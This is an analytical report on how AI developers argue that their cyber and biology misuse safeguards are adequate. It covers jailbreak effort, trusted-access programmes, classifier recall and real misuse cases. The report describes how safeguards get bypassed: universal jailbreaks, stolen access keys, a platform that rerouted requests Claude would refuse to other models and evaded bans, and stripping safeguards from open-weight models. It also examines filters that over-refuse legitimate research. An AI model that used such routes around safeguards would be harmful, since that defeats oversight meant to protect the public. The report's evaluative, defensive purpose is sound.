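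## Why does cyber misuse need a different argument?

The argument about biological misuse assumes that a novice needs months of help, which gives the developer time to respond. Cyberattacks can be much faster. Astra needed no more than 12 hours to break into a hardened operating system, although it had the source code. A jailbreak that works only one day in every five to ten may slow down a project that lasts months, but an attacker using a model like Astra might need only one day.

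Cybersecurity also has many more legitimate users who need dangerous help than biology does. In biology, Anthropic can block most research tasks on Fable, its most capable widely available model, and send them to a weaker one. Doing the same in security would block a whole profession. A company that pays someone to test its network wants that person to do what a criminal would do, such as getting in by unexpected means and moving from machine to machine. Anthropic says the difference is who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A classifier can process the commands, but the authorisation is usually in a contract outside the conversation.

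An attacker can also divide an operation into permitted steps and spread them over several accounts. Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 treat debugging and questions about historical vulnerabilities as benign, and scanning public systems as low-risk, though someone planning a break-in might want help with all three. OpenAI looks for patterns across conversations, but it doesn't always know which user is behind each one. Businesses that build products on its models can attach a user identifier to each request, but if they don't, thousands of people may look like one account.

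### OpenAI's argument for GPT-5.6

OpenAI's threat model for GPT-5.6 concentrates on three disasters:

- an intrusion into the systems that control industrial equipment
- an attack on widely used software that spreads by itself from machine to machine
- a multibillion-dollar intrusion into international banking

OpenAI argues that existing attackers, including mid-tier nation states and criminal groups, lack the skills, staff, hardware or money to do these things without getting caught. GPT-5.6 makes parts of the work easier, but OpenAI doubts that it removes these bottlenecks, especially when the target is hardened. The safeguards also have the more modest aim of stopping moderately skilled people from attacking large numbers of poorly protected systems. The case therefore combines an inability argument about hardened targets with a mitigation argument.

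For mitigation, OpenAI says it worries mainly about universal jailbreaks. Serious help with an attack takes dozens to hundreds of turns. If every turn needs its own jailbreak, the model performs worse and the attacker's effort increases "exponentially". Whether it rises that fast depends on what happens after the safeguards block an attempt.

| | Tries for a 10-turn attack | Tries for a 100-turn attack |
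|---|---|---|
| The attacker can retry a blocked turn | about 11 | about 111 |
| Every block forces the attacker to start again | about 19 | about 376,000 |

The attacker's effort grows exponentially only in the second row. An attacker can usually save files and notes from earlier turns, so the first row is probably more realistic unless OpenAI also closes the account. OpenAI's argument about narrow jailbreaks therefore depends on enforcement as well as classifiers.

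AISI's tests are a more serious problem because they concern the kind of jailbreak OpenAI considers most important. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours, and some of them worked throughout long tasks. The monitor's 80.6% recall is little reassurance if one jailbreak can defeat it repeatedly. OpenAI's best reply is that outsiders, who have less access than AISI, would take longer to find one.

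The inability part of the argument had stronger support. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol never completed an attack on a hardened target. AISI was most confident that Sol could attack small, weakly secured networks, which the safeguards are supposed to protect from moderately skilled attackers. The evidence is therefore stronger for OpenAI's claim about the three disasters than for its claim about mass attacks on easy targets.

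### Do defenders gain more than attackers?

Another reason OpenAI gives for releasing GPT-5.6 widely is that the model is better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, so broad access currently does more good than harm. OpenAI expects this advantage may shrink as models get better at attacking.

The argument is plausible, but it depends on how quickly defenders act. Suppose defenders first use the model to close 60% of all flaws, and attackers then use it to exploit twice as many of the remaining flaws as they would have without it. Successful attacks fall to 80% of their previous number (2 × 0.4). If attackers exploit three times as many, successful attacks rise to 120% (3 × 0.4). An organisation that fixes nothing suffers twice as many attacks as before in the first case and three times as many in the second.

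There is good evidence that defenders can use these models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that a specialised version, GPT-5.6-Cyber, found a serious flaw in Chrome, which Google then fixed. A Mozilla engineer quoted in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) says each round of work with Anthropic's models has left fewer and subtler bugs in Firefox.

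But finding a flaw helps defenders only after someone has fixed it and users have installed the fix. GPT-5.6-Cyber also found more than 400 flaws in one operating system's kernel that could give an attacker greater control of a machine, and fixing them is a lot of work for its maintainers. Poorly funded organisations may need help even to start. After attacks on US water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free use of its models, along with technical assistance.

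Even if broad access does more good than harm, the risk of a catastrophe may still be too high. A model could help prevent a thousand small intrusions and still make an attack on the banking system more likely. A safety case has to show that the risk of such an attack is below a stated level, whatever the model's other benefits.

### What changed when Astra reached Critical

OpenAI could no longer rely on the inability argument for Astra, because a Critical rating means the model can attack hardened targets. OpenAI still considers much the same three disasters, but now assesses risk "at the operation and campaign level". For each disaster, it considers whether Astra reduces the skill, time, money or effort needed to find flaws, turn them into reliable attacks and sustain an intrusion.

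From its tests, the firm Irregular estimated that Astra's cost per solved challenge was about a third of Sol's, assuming the same price per token, which suggests that money is becoming less of a bottleneck. Avoiding detection may still be a bottleneck, since Astra's average success rate was 52% on Irregular's small evasion challenges, compared with 100% on those for exploiting vulnerabilities and simulating network attacks.

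OpenAI also takes narrow jailbreaks more seriously than it did for GPT-5.6. It still prioritizes reusable ones, but it now tracks a jailbreak that works on only one task if that task is an important step towards severe harm. This change is sensible because, if a model can find and exploit an unknown browser flaw in a single run, one successful jailbreak could give an attacker the hardest part of an operation.

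Recall is measured over conversations, so assessing whole operations requires different evidence. A direct test would give a red team a complete goal, let it spread the work over several accounts and products, and record whether anyone noticed before the team finished. OpenAI tests Astra's safeguards on long exploit-development tasks but doesn't describe a test of a whole operation.

Astra's stricter refusal boundary for higher-risk accounts should make persistent misuse harder, but only after OpenAI has identified an account as higher-risk. If someone spreads permitted steps over several new accounts, OpenAI might never identify any of those accounts.

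OpenAI also narrowed access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities. It planned to give them to a small group of testers first and then to more defenders through Daybreak, its trusted access programme for cybersecurity. Other users get Astra with the full cyber safeguards.

### Trusted access and the burden of proof

OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two tiers. When OpenAI expanded it in August 2026, Daybreak Blue gave approved defenders GPT-5.6 Sol without system-level blocking of cyber requests, although the model itself could still refuse. Daybreak Red gave them GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less often. Both tiers keep some monitoring.

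OpenAI measured how many security tasks its models complete with and without Daybreak Blue. A proof-of-concept exploit shows that an attacker could actually use a flaw, which helps defenders decide what to fix first.

| Model and access | Proof-of-concept exploit tasks completed | Red-teaming tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 5% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 90% | 66% |
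| GPT-6 Astra, standard | 2.4% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Daybreak Blue | 92% | 76.9% |

With Daybreak Blue, both models also completed every task that involved finding, analysing and patching flaws. Access was still limited for a separate set of advanced requests, such as bypassing login checks and chaining exploits. Astra with Daybreak Blue fully completed only 3.5% of these, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% through Daybreak Red.

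OpenAI presents the figures as evidence that its safeguards don't prevent useful defensive work. The standard safeguards also appear strict, since Astra left 97.6% of the exploit tasks unfinished. But the test measures ordinary task completion, so it doesn't show how well the safeguards resist a jailbreak.

An approved account may be more useful to an attacker than a jailbreak, because it raises Astra's completion of exploit tasks from 2.4% to 92% without the attacker having to defeat a classifier. OpenAI obtained Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench with Daybreak Blue access, so anyone who takes over such an account probably gets much of the ability that led to the Critical rating. The safety case then depends on OpenAI keeping malicious people out of the programme and noticing those who get in.

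Improving classifiers can make little difference at that point. Suppose 1,000 attackers use standard accounts and the classifiers stop 99% of them, so ten succeed. The trusted access programme has 20,000 accounts, and attackers obtain one in 1,000, which gives 20 more people access. If the developer improves its classifiers until they stop 99.9%, the total falls only from 30 to 21. Halving the number of approved accounts that attackers obtain would reduce it to 20, even with the classifiers still at 99%.

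OpenAI relies on identity checks, monitoring, legal attestations and restrictions on use. Since 1 September 2026, it has also required individual members to use hardware security keys, physical devices that make a stolen password much less useful. The keys do little to prevent fraudulent applications or misuse by approved employees. The published description of Daybreak doesn't give the rate at which OpenAI approves the wrong people or loses control of accounts, so a reviewer can't yet do this calculation with real numbers.

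Vetting may also have to extend beyond OpenAI's direct customers, because OpenAI lets approved partners build Daybreak models into their own security products and services. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) names Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike among these partners. The safety case then needs evidence about how partners control what their customers can do with the models.

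### Anthropic's two versions of one model

Anthropic gives the same underlying model two names, which makes the division between ordinary and vetted users more visible. Fable has strong cyber and biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and is available to vetted organisations. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic at first offered Mythos 5 only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. By November, when Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations could apply for Mythos through expanded verification programmes.

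When Fable's classifiers block a cyber request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic therefore needs a mitigation argument for Fable and an inability argument for Opus 4.8, because the fallback is safe only if the older model can't give an attacker the help that the classifiers blocked.

Anthropic trained Fable 5's classifiers to distinguish four categories of request:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
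|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other models can't | Block until Anthropic can better restrict access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
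| Benign | Debugging, installing fixes, analysing existing malware | Allow |

Anthropic deliberately blocks many low-risk requests and some benign ones. It calls this a "safety margin" and made it larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A request has to look clearly safe to get through, so a dangerous one is less likely to. Some of Fable 5's false alarms therefore result from this policy, and a better classifier would let Anthropic reduce them without accepting more risk.

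The line between high-risk and low-risk searches for flaws depends on what other widely available models can do. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw that became public in December 2021. Before then, a jailbreak that made a model discover the flaw would have been serious. Today it would not help an attacker, because every scanner detects the flaw. A classifier's measured recall can therefore go out of date even if neither the classifier nor the traffic changes, because requests move between categories as other models improve. Anthropic has already moved its line once, when it designed Fable 5.1's safeguards to allow searches for vulnerabilities in source code while blocking the same risky dual-use exchanges as Fable 5's.

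Vetted users can get more help through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has had three tiers since October 2026.

| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 |
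| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 |

Every tier forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data. The checks become stricter as the permitted work becomes more dangerous. An individual may have to show a government ID and take a live photograph. Red Team applicants need evidence of their professional work, and Anthropic and the US government together review every application for Specialized Access.

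Some of this protection relies on organisations attesting that they have the required security controls, such as background checks for red teams, which is weaker evidence than an inspection. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days, and until 15 December 2026 it will accept access keys in this tier that last up to a week. Stolen keys are a realistic danger, since a few of Anthropic's contractors used one to reach Mythos Preview.

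### What a count of blocks can show

OpenAI says Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier ones, but they don't necessarily detect ten times as large a share of misuse. If the earlier safeguards caught more than 10% of dangerous activity, better recall alone couldn't produce a tenfold increase, because recall can't exceed 100%. Some of the increase would have to come from more attempts at misuse, a broader policy or more false alarms.

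Suppose a service has 200 dangerous conversations. Its old safeguards blocked 1,000 conversations, including 100 of the dangerous ones, so recall was 50%. The new safeguards block 10,000, but that total alone doesn't determine recall. If it includes 190 dangerous conversations, recall has risen to 95%. If it still includes only 100, recall hasn't changed, and all 9,000 extra blocks are false alarms.

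Anthropic's latest figures are ambiguous in the opposite way. Help Net Security reports that in early testing Fable 5.2 produced about 60% fewer cyber blocks than Fable 5.1, while Anthropic said its safeguards were just as robust. The drop could mean that the classifier raises fewer false alarms, which would be an improvement, or that it misses more attacks. A developer could distinguish these by running both versions on the same labelled examples and publishing recall and false alarms for each.

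Anthropic has given a more direct measurement for one attack. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, a new classifier blocks a jailbreak found by Amazon researchers "in over 99% of cases". As with OpenAI's fixes, this result gives little indication of how hard another jailbreak would be to find.

### Complaints from defenders

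Axios reports that many defenders face high refusal rates across frontier models. In the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026), one writer complained about asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, about a computer worm that targets the tool itself. The writer asked which files the worm searched and where it sent stolen access tokens, which a defender needs to know to find infected machines, but Claude's safeguards blocked the question. Anthropic's later rules for Fable 5 classify malware analysis as benign, so the block was a mistake by that standard.

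The usual reply is that legitimate users should apply for trusted access. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* describes how this worked for Helton, a security researcher who got approval for dual-use work a few days after registering. That wait is reasonable before a planned project, but long for someone whose network is already under attack.

Vetting doesn't end the refusals either. Researchers with access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier specialised model, complained that it kept refusing them. OpenAI found that it completed only 57.3% of a set of advanced requests, compared with 95.0% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Anthropic warns approved users that its safeguards may still block permitted work, though it says it is reducing these errors. High demand has also pushed reviews for its Red Team Access tier beyond their two-week target. Independent researchers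 can't apply for that tier, so those who develop exploits to demonstrate serious flaws have to join an organisation or use a less restricted model.

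## What does use in the real world show?

After release, a developer can compare its tests with how people use the model. Suppose the developer assumed in its safety case that misuse would come from novices who need help in the laboratory, but the misuse it finds comes from trained scientists who want help with grant applications. The threat model is then incomplete, and the test set probably leaves out important requests.

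This evidence is limited because undetected misuse leaves no record. A developer that finds five cases has found half of all misuse if there were ten cases, and 1% if there were 500. If it finds more cases the next year, misuse may have increased or detection may have improved.

A method ecologists use to count animals could give a rough estimate of how much misuse goes undetected. Suppose one detection method finds 20 cases of misuse, another finds 15, and five appear on both lists. The second detection method found a quarter of the first one's cases, so it may find about a quarter of all cases. The total would then be about 60, twice the 30 the developer knows about. This estimate assumes that the two detection methods work independently and that all cases are equally easy to find. Careful attackers would probably escape both, so the real total is likely to be higher.

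### Five biological cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which researchers used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic believes it is the first company to publish such evidence about its own platform.

| Research | Help from Claude | Effect of the classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Requested for a grant application, later given for editing | Blocked the application |
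| Adaptation of avian influenza to mammals | Planning, data analysis and editing over several weeks | Confined the work to weaker models |
| How orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade immunity | A complete grant application in about an hour | Did not block it |
| A collection of venom toxins and software to optimise them | Development of both | Largely did not block it |
| Computer redesign of toxins for a national programme | Research and progress reports | Largely did not block it |

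The chikungunya case shows that a successful block may achieve little. In May 2026, a classifier stopped the grant application, which concerned work at a military research institute. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and was soon using subscriptions under new identities. The platform's users also kept reaching Claude through partners whose service retains no record of what people write. The research continued, and Claude helped edit its results, which described the work in more innocuous terms. A test that counted the first request as a successful detection would not have measured anything that happened afterwards.

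Anthropic treats the influenza case as a success for its safeguards. Its classifiers block this kind of work on stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic thinks gave mostly clerical help. This interpretation is plausible, but it relies on an inability argument, that the weaker models aren't capable enough to give dangerous help. It also leaves out any help the researcher got from other companies, which Anthropic can't see.

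In the two toxin cases, the classifiers mostly let the work through by design, because Anthropic had built them to keep known weapons from novices. The users in all five cases were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. They differ from the novice in Anthropic's safety argument in both what they know and what they want from the model.

However, the absence of novices from the five cases is not evidence that novices aren't trying, because Anthropic selected unusual and notable cases and doesn't report how many beginners its classifiers blocked. Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, a search that would mostly find professional scientists. It found about 35 research efforts, most of which were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable dual-use potential. So most of the work was probably legitimate, even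 in a group that Anthropic had reason to suspect.

In *Anthropic report*, the physician Céline Gounder (2026) summarises the cases as five concerning chats that Anthropic voluntarily blocked. Anthropic banned accounts, but in three of the cases Claude had already given most of the help. Gounder also says that no law requires these measures.

Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't reliably determine what an expert intends, and that trusted access is therefore the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities. It also wants providers to retain enough data to detect misuse. The cases support both positions, although a vetting programme would have trouble assessing scientists like these, who have real credentials and legitimate reasons for much of their work.

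### What attackers did with Claude

The cyber cases leave much less doubt about intent. Anthropic describes, among others:

- a Russian espionage group whose AI agents rebuilt its malware whenever security products detected it, and which targeted more than 20 organisations
- suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters, who took data belonging to about 200 customers of one software company
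- a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates, that targeted about 50 organisations and ran an automated search for unknown software flaws
- a French-speaking activist who attacked political organisations and took about 140,000 records from one campaign platform

These cases fit OpenAI's concern that AI lets moderately skilled people attack many poorly protected systems. They also show how little time a developer has to respond. In one intrusion, the ShinyHunters affiliates went from a single stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. A ban the next day could prevent further attacks but would come too late to stop that one.

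Account bans are even weaker when attackers use other people's accounts. The French-speaking activist worked for a month using only stolen access keys and mixed the attacks with the owners' normal traffic. Identity checks would have confirmed that the owners were legitimate customers. A developer that counts the difficulty of opening a new account as part of its protection should also estimate how easily an attacker can steal an existing one.

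Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, and notes that safeguards greatly reduce the harmful cyber work these models can do. The absence of such activity is weak evidence that the safeguards work. The cases run from December 2025 to August 2026, but Fable 5 came out only in June and was restricted for much of that month. Attackers may also have had little reason to try it when less protected models already did what they wanted.

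OpenAI's earlier findings were less alarming. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, and that attackers were using AI to speed up familiar methods without gaining new offensive abilities. In Anthropic's later cases, attackers did find new flaws. The Chinese-speaking group found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month, and the activist exploited a previously undocumented flaw on at least four websites.

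This may reflect better models, but the two companies have different users and choose their own examples. Neither company's cases show what the attackers would have achieved without AI, so they can't replace a measurement of uplift.

Some of the evidence also depends on attackers being careless. In *Cyber Operation* (2025), OpenAI says it linked a set of malware developers to Russian-speaking criminal groups because the developers posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel. More discreet criminals would be harder to identify. The case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) are mostly about scams and covert influence, and none are about biology. There may still have been biological misuse that OpenAI didn't include in that report.

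### Biologists who get refused

In *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues tested whether AI agents can tell legitimate biology from disguised hazards. The team works mainly at American Wetware and LatchBio and presents the benchmark as a way to make AI agents usable in biotech research, so it may have an interest in showing that current filters are too strict.

The benchmark has 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks that conceal a hazard. One routine task resembles work on antivenom and openly mentions a snake toxin. One hazardous task asks for help producing an unnamed protein, and only the attached data reveals that the protein is toxic. The researchers ran each task three times on 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it act as an agent.

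Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on hazardous ones. Nearly every system refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. The two rates were closely correlated across systems (r = 0.91), which suggests that the systems differed mainly in how strict they were and much less in how well they recognised danger.

Most refusals came from the providers' filters, before the model could examine the data. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of routine tasks, and the model itself refused another 4%. The refusal rate on hazardous tasks was about 13%. At those rates, the benchmark would produce about 27 refusals of routine tasks and six of hazardous ones, so a refusal would be evidence that a task was harmless.

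This result doesn't show that filters block more legitimate work than misuse in real traffic, because Wintermute and colleagues deliberately filled the routine tasks with suspicious words and removed them from the hazardous ones. That is the hardest combination for a filter that reads prompts. Some routine tasks are also dual-use, so a developer might reasonably choose to refuse them. The newest models tested were Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so the results may not apply to later systems. The study is still good evidence that filters are vulnerable to misleading wording, because a trained scientist could easily make a dangerous request sound routine.

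Letting the model reason about the data helped only a little. When the researchers asked GPT-5.5 and Grok to judge the tasks instead of performing them, the models correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6% of the hazardous ones. But in one set-up, GPT-5.5's own refusals of routine tasks rose to 20%. These figures are uncertain because few tasks got past the filters, but they don't yet support the idea that reasoning will catch more hazards without also blocking more research.

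There is little other data on how much safeguards hinder researchers. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tested 19 models on biology prompts, points out that no shared evidence supports developers' claims that they refuse legitimate science less often. SecureBio's BioTIER test has 144 benign prompts, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). If OpenAI used the same set, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly refused one or two of them and Astra about seven. Production refusal rates such as Anthropic's cover far more conversations but aren't given separately for biologists.

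Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because sophisticated users can make dangerous work look ordinary. A blanket block would probably have stopped the orthopoxvirus application that Opus 5 wrote, but it also sends nearly every biologist to a weaker model. After Fable 5, however, Anthropic loosened its cybersecurity restrictions on searching source code for flaws.

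False alarms can weaken the safety case. Legitimate researchers who are regularly blocked have a good reason to build or buy tools that avoid the filters, and people with worse motives can use the same tools. For example, the developer of the chikungunya platform had Claude write much of the code that sent sensitive requests elsewhere, and described the job as a way to reduce excessive refusals.

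### Where blocked users go

When Claude would refuse a request, the platform sent it to a competitor's model instead. Before releasing the service, the platform's developer tested it with such requests, and the test failed if any of them reached Claude. To Anthropic, this would look like a fall in attempted misuse, because the classifiers would have fewer requests to block. An AI developer that presents a falling number of blocks as evidence of safety therefore has to rule out that users have moved to another model.

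The attackers that companies catch commonly use several models. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that it was increasingly disrupting people who appeared to do so, and its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) again describes attackers using different models at different stages of their work.

Open-weight models are the hardest alternative to control, because anyone can download them and run them without the developer's monitoring. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, tested several and found that they were about as capable as frontier models. Removing the safeguards was very easy and cheap. Steph Guerra, who leads this work, warns that getting information from a model is only one small step towards an attack, so the study does not show that these models would enable someone to build a weapon.

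It is also hard to say how dangerous most open-weight models are. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed how developers had evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the paper's criteria, and most met none.

For cyber tasks, AISI estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones. If that lag applied to Astra, an open-weight model with similar cyber abilities would appear between January and April 2027. Safeguards on Astra would then mainly delay attackers' access to those abilities, which is valuable if defenders use the time to fix flaws. The estimate doesn't apply to biology, where the tasks and obstacles are different.

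A developer has some control over this lag, because its own model may shorten it. Anthropic says that seven labs in China have run covert campaigns since February 2026 to train their own models on Claude's answers. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. In Anthropic's research, models trained this way could gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when few of the exchanges concerned those subjects, and Claude's safeguards did not carry over. Anthropic competes with these labs, so it has a commercial interest in the issue. But if its claims are right, a safety case for a closed model should cover how the model's answers could help train less protected ones.

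### Total risk and added risk

Displacement changes what a claim about risk means. In the worked example from the uplift model, attackers succeed 0.078 times a year without AI, 0.177 times with the safeguarded assistant and 0.39 times with the unguarded one. Now suppose they can also use an open-weight model that raises their chance of success by 3 percentage points for every 100 days of work. If they always choose the more useful option, the results are:

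| AI that attackers can use | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.078 |
| Open-weight model only | 0.234 |
| Open-weight model and safeguarded assistant | 0.234 |
| Open-weight model and unguarded assistant | 0.39 |

The safeguarded assistant now adds nothing to the risk, because attackers do better with the open-weight model. The safeguards still prevent 0.156 successes a year, compared with the 0.213 they would prevent if there were no open-weight model. But total risk is three times what it would be without AI, and improving the assistant's classifiers can't reduce that risk.

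If the open-weight model becomes as capable as the unguarded assistant, attackers succeed 0.39 times a year whatever the developer does. The developer could then correctly claim that its model adds no risk, even without safeguards. Two companies with equally capable unguarded models could both make this claim, even though the risk would fall if both added safeguards and no third model were available.

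A safety case therefore has to name the alternative against which it measures added risk. A company deciding whether to release a model can reasonably compare it with the best alternative already available. A government that wants to know whether the public is safe needs to know the total risk. Publishing both measures would also prevent a developer from presenting its competitors' carelessness as an improvement in its own safety.

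The assumption that attackers always switch to the best alternative is probably too pessimistic about safeguards. The influenza researcher exchanged thousands of messages with two of Anthropic's weaker models, although stronger ones existed elsewhere. The chikungunya platform's operator kept coming back to Claude after being banned, which suggests the alternatives were worse for at least some tasks. Some people will not know which model to use or how to remove its safeguards. But these are only a few examples, and no published study of deployment measures how many blocked users switch.

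### The other layers

In August, RAND (2026) published a strategy for preventing AI-enabled biological attacks. The strategy starts from total risk, and model safeguards belong to only one part of it.

| Purpose | Number of measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict dangerous information and tools | 3 | Safeguards for open models, managed access |
| Restrict materials | 1 | Screening of products and customers |
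| Deter attacks | 3 | Early warning, attribution, rapid response to outbreaks |
| Detect misuse | 2 | Monitoring of AI use, shared warnings |

Screening orders for genetic material matters particularly for displaced users. Someone who gets instructions from an open-weight model may still need to order the material, and a supplier can check the order without knowing which model wrote the instructions. Shared warnings help when a project is split across AI companies and each sees only a harmless-looking part. Anthropic passed its findings about the chikungunya platform to other AI companies, but the operator still returned.

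The value of each layer depends on the attacker. Guerra thinks model safeguards might stop a lone actor but would not alone slow a sophisticated state weapons programme, though early detection and attribution might deter one. Most safety cases for biological misuse concentrate on the lone actor, but the real-world cases Anthropic has published mostly involve researchers with links to state institutions. If any of those researchers did intend harm, better classifiers would help least against them.

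In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Guerra says that most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed. But some of the layers of safeguards will take years to build, and RAND expects several to lose effectiveness if the United States acts alone. A developer that relies on these layers in a safety case today has to show that they already work where people use its model.

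## What do outside reviewers ask for before they accept the claim?

Developers usually choose the tests of their own safeguards, run many of them and decide which results to publish. An outside reviewer has to judge whether those results support the claim that the remaining risk is acceptable. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends a five-step process, and a reviewer can check each step. The table gives invented examples of what a reviewer could accept and what they should send back.

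| Step | Acceptable | Not acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| State the requirement | A novice with $30,000 loses at least 60 days getting past the safeguards | Users must not misuse the model |
| Describe the safeguards | Every safeguard, the products it runs on and the users who are exempt | The model has several layers of protection |
| Gather evidence | Attacks on each layer and on the whole system, including those that succeeded | One recall figure for one classifier |
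| Plan later assessments | A new red-team test every three months and after each change to the classifiers | The developer will keep monitoring the situation |
| Justify the conclusion | An argument from each result to the requirement | A list of results, with no reason why they are enough |

AISI suggests that developers derive requirements from their existing rules. For example, a rule that forbids malicious cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent people from using the model for such attacks. No developer could meet that requirement literally, because someone will always get past the safeguards. AISI also recommends specifying the attackers and the assumptions, which makes the requirement more realistic. A reviewer also needs a numerical threshold, because without one the developer can call almost any test result a success.

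The description of safeguards should cover three types. System safeguards, such as classifiers, stop people who can use the model from getting harmful help. Access safeguards, such as identity checks, keep attackers away from the model. Maintenance safeguards, such as bug bounties, keep the others effective as attacks change. AISI's process doesn't cover theft of the model, so a reviewer has to ask for separate evidence on that. The description should also cover where each safeguard runs. In 2025, Anthropic's classifiers were switched off on contractor platforms, which a perfect description of the classifiers themselves could have missed.

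AISI lists red-team exercises, tests on fixed sets of examples and automated attacks as evidence, and wants third parties to gather or assess it. A reviewer shouldn't accept results from a fixed set alone, because the examples can't adapt to the defence. A red-team test of the whole system is also incomplete, because even if every attack fails, the reviewer doesn't know which layer stopped the attacks or what would happen if that layer broke.

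AISI wants the final justification to cover the period after release as well as the day of release. A reviewer could therefore reject a case that was sound at release if the developer later replaced its classifiers without repeating the tests. AISI's process doesn't specify how strong safeguards need to be, a problem Clymer and colleagues try to solve in their example safety case.

### What makes the evidence convincing?

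A reviewer first needs to know which attacker the developer has in mind. A ten-day delay might stop a bored student, but it would hardly affect a group with a year to spend. Unless the developer names the attacker in advance, it can wait for the test results and then pick an attacker that its safeguards would have stopped.

Domain experts should write the harmful requests, because the engineers who build a classifier may not know which questions would help an attacker most. CDT (2024), an American digital-rights group, also asked for subject experts on red teams, and for developers to teach those teams common ways around safeguards. A virologist who is bad at jailbreaking gives up too soon, so the safeguards look stronger than they are. An expert jailbreaker who knows no virology may mistake a useless answer for a success, which makes the safeguards look weaker than they are.

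The developer should not see all the requests. SecureBio keeps some of its tasks private and checks whether models do worse on them. Suppose a system refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests that the developer has seen, but only 80 of 100 equally hard ones that the developer hasn't seen. The gap of 15 percentage points is more than three times its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance. With only 20 requests in each set, the same gap would be about one and a half standard errors and could easily be due to chance. SecureBio also gives developers only summary scores, so that they can't tune a model to particular tasks.

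Testers need skill and a reason to try hard, so those in the example safety case earn a bonus for each success. SecureBio has a rule that its funding must never depend on its results, but the two practices suit different jobs. A bonus for finding jailbreaks encourages a tester to keep looking, and anyone can check whether a jailbreak works. A reviewer's opinion of the whole safety case is much harder to check, so it would be worthless if the reviewer were paid to reach a particular conclusion. Neither testers nor reviewers should own shares in the developer.

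The developer also has to show that it tested the system it released. SecureBio asks for a version as close as possible to the released one, with the same tools, reasoning settings and safeguards, and reports which version it received. It also asks for a version without safety filters or safety training, to find out what an attacker would gain by defeating them. The released system may still differ from the one tested. For example, a configuration problem prevented AISI from confirming GPT-5.5's final safeguards. A simple check is to send the same known harmful requests through every product after release and compare the responses with the test results.

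Grey-box access makes a failed attack more informative. If testers who can see the classifier's decisions still can't get past it, outsiders of similar skill probably can't either. Testers can also see why an attack failed. A block is better evidence if the classifier detected the danger than if it responded to an odd word, which the next attacker could leave out.

Reviewers need both the recall and the false positive rate, measured on the same version of the classifier at the same threshold. Otherwise a developer could test the classifier at a strict setting and release it at a lenient one.

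Reviewers also need to know how uncertain the figures are. Suppose the requirement is a recall of at least 95% and the classifier catches 96% of the test examples. With 500 examples, the 95% confidence interval extends down to about 94%, so the developer has not yet shown that it meets the requirement. With 3,000 examples, the lower end is just over 95%. A safeguard that works in a chatbot may also work less well in another company's software, so CDT wanted developers to tell companies that build on their models how uncertain it is that the test results apply to those companies' products.

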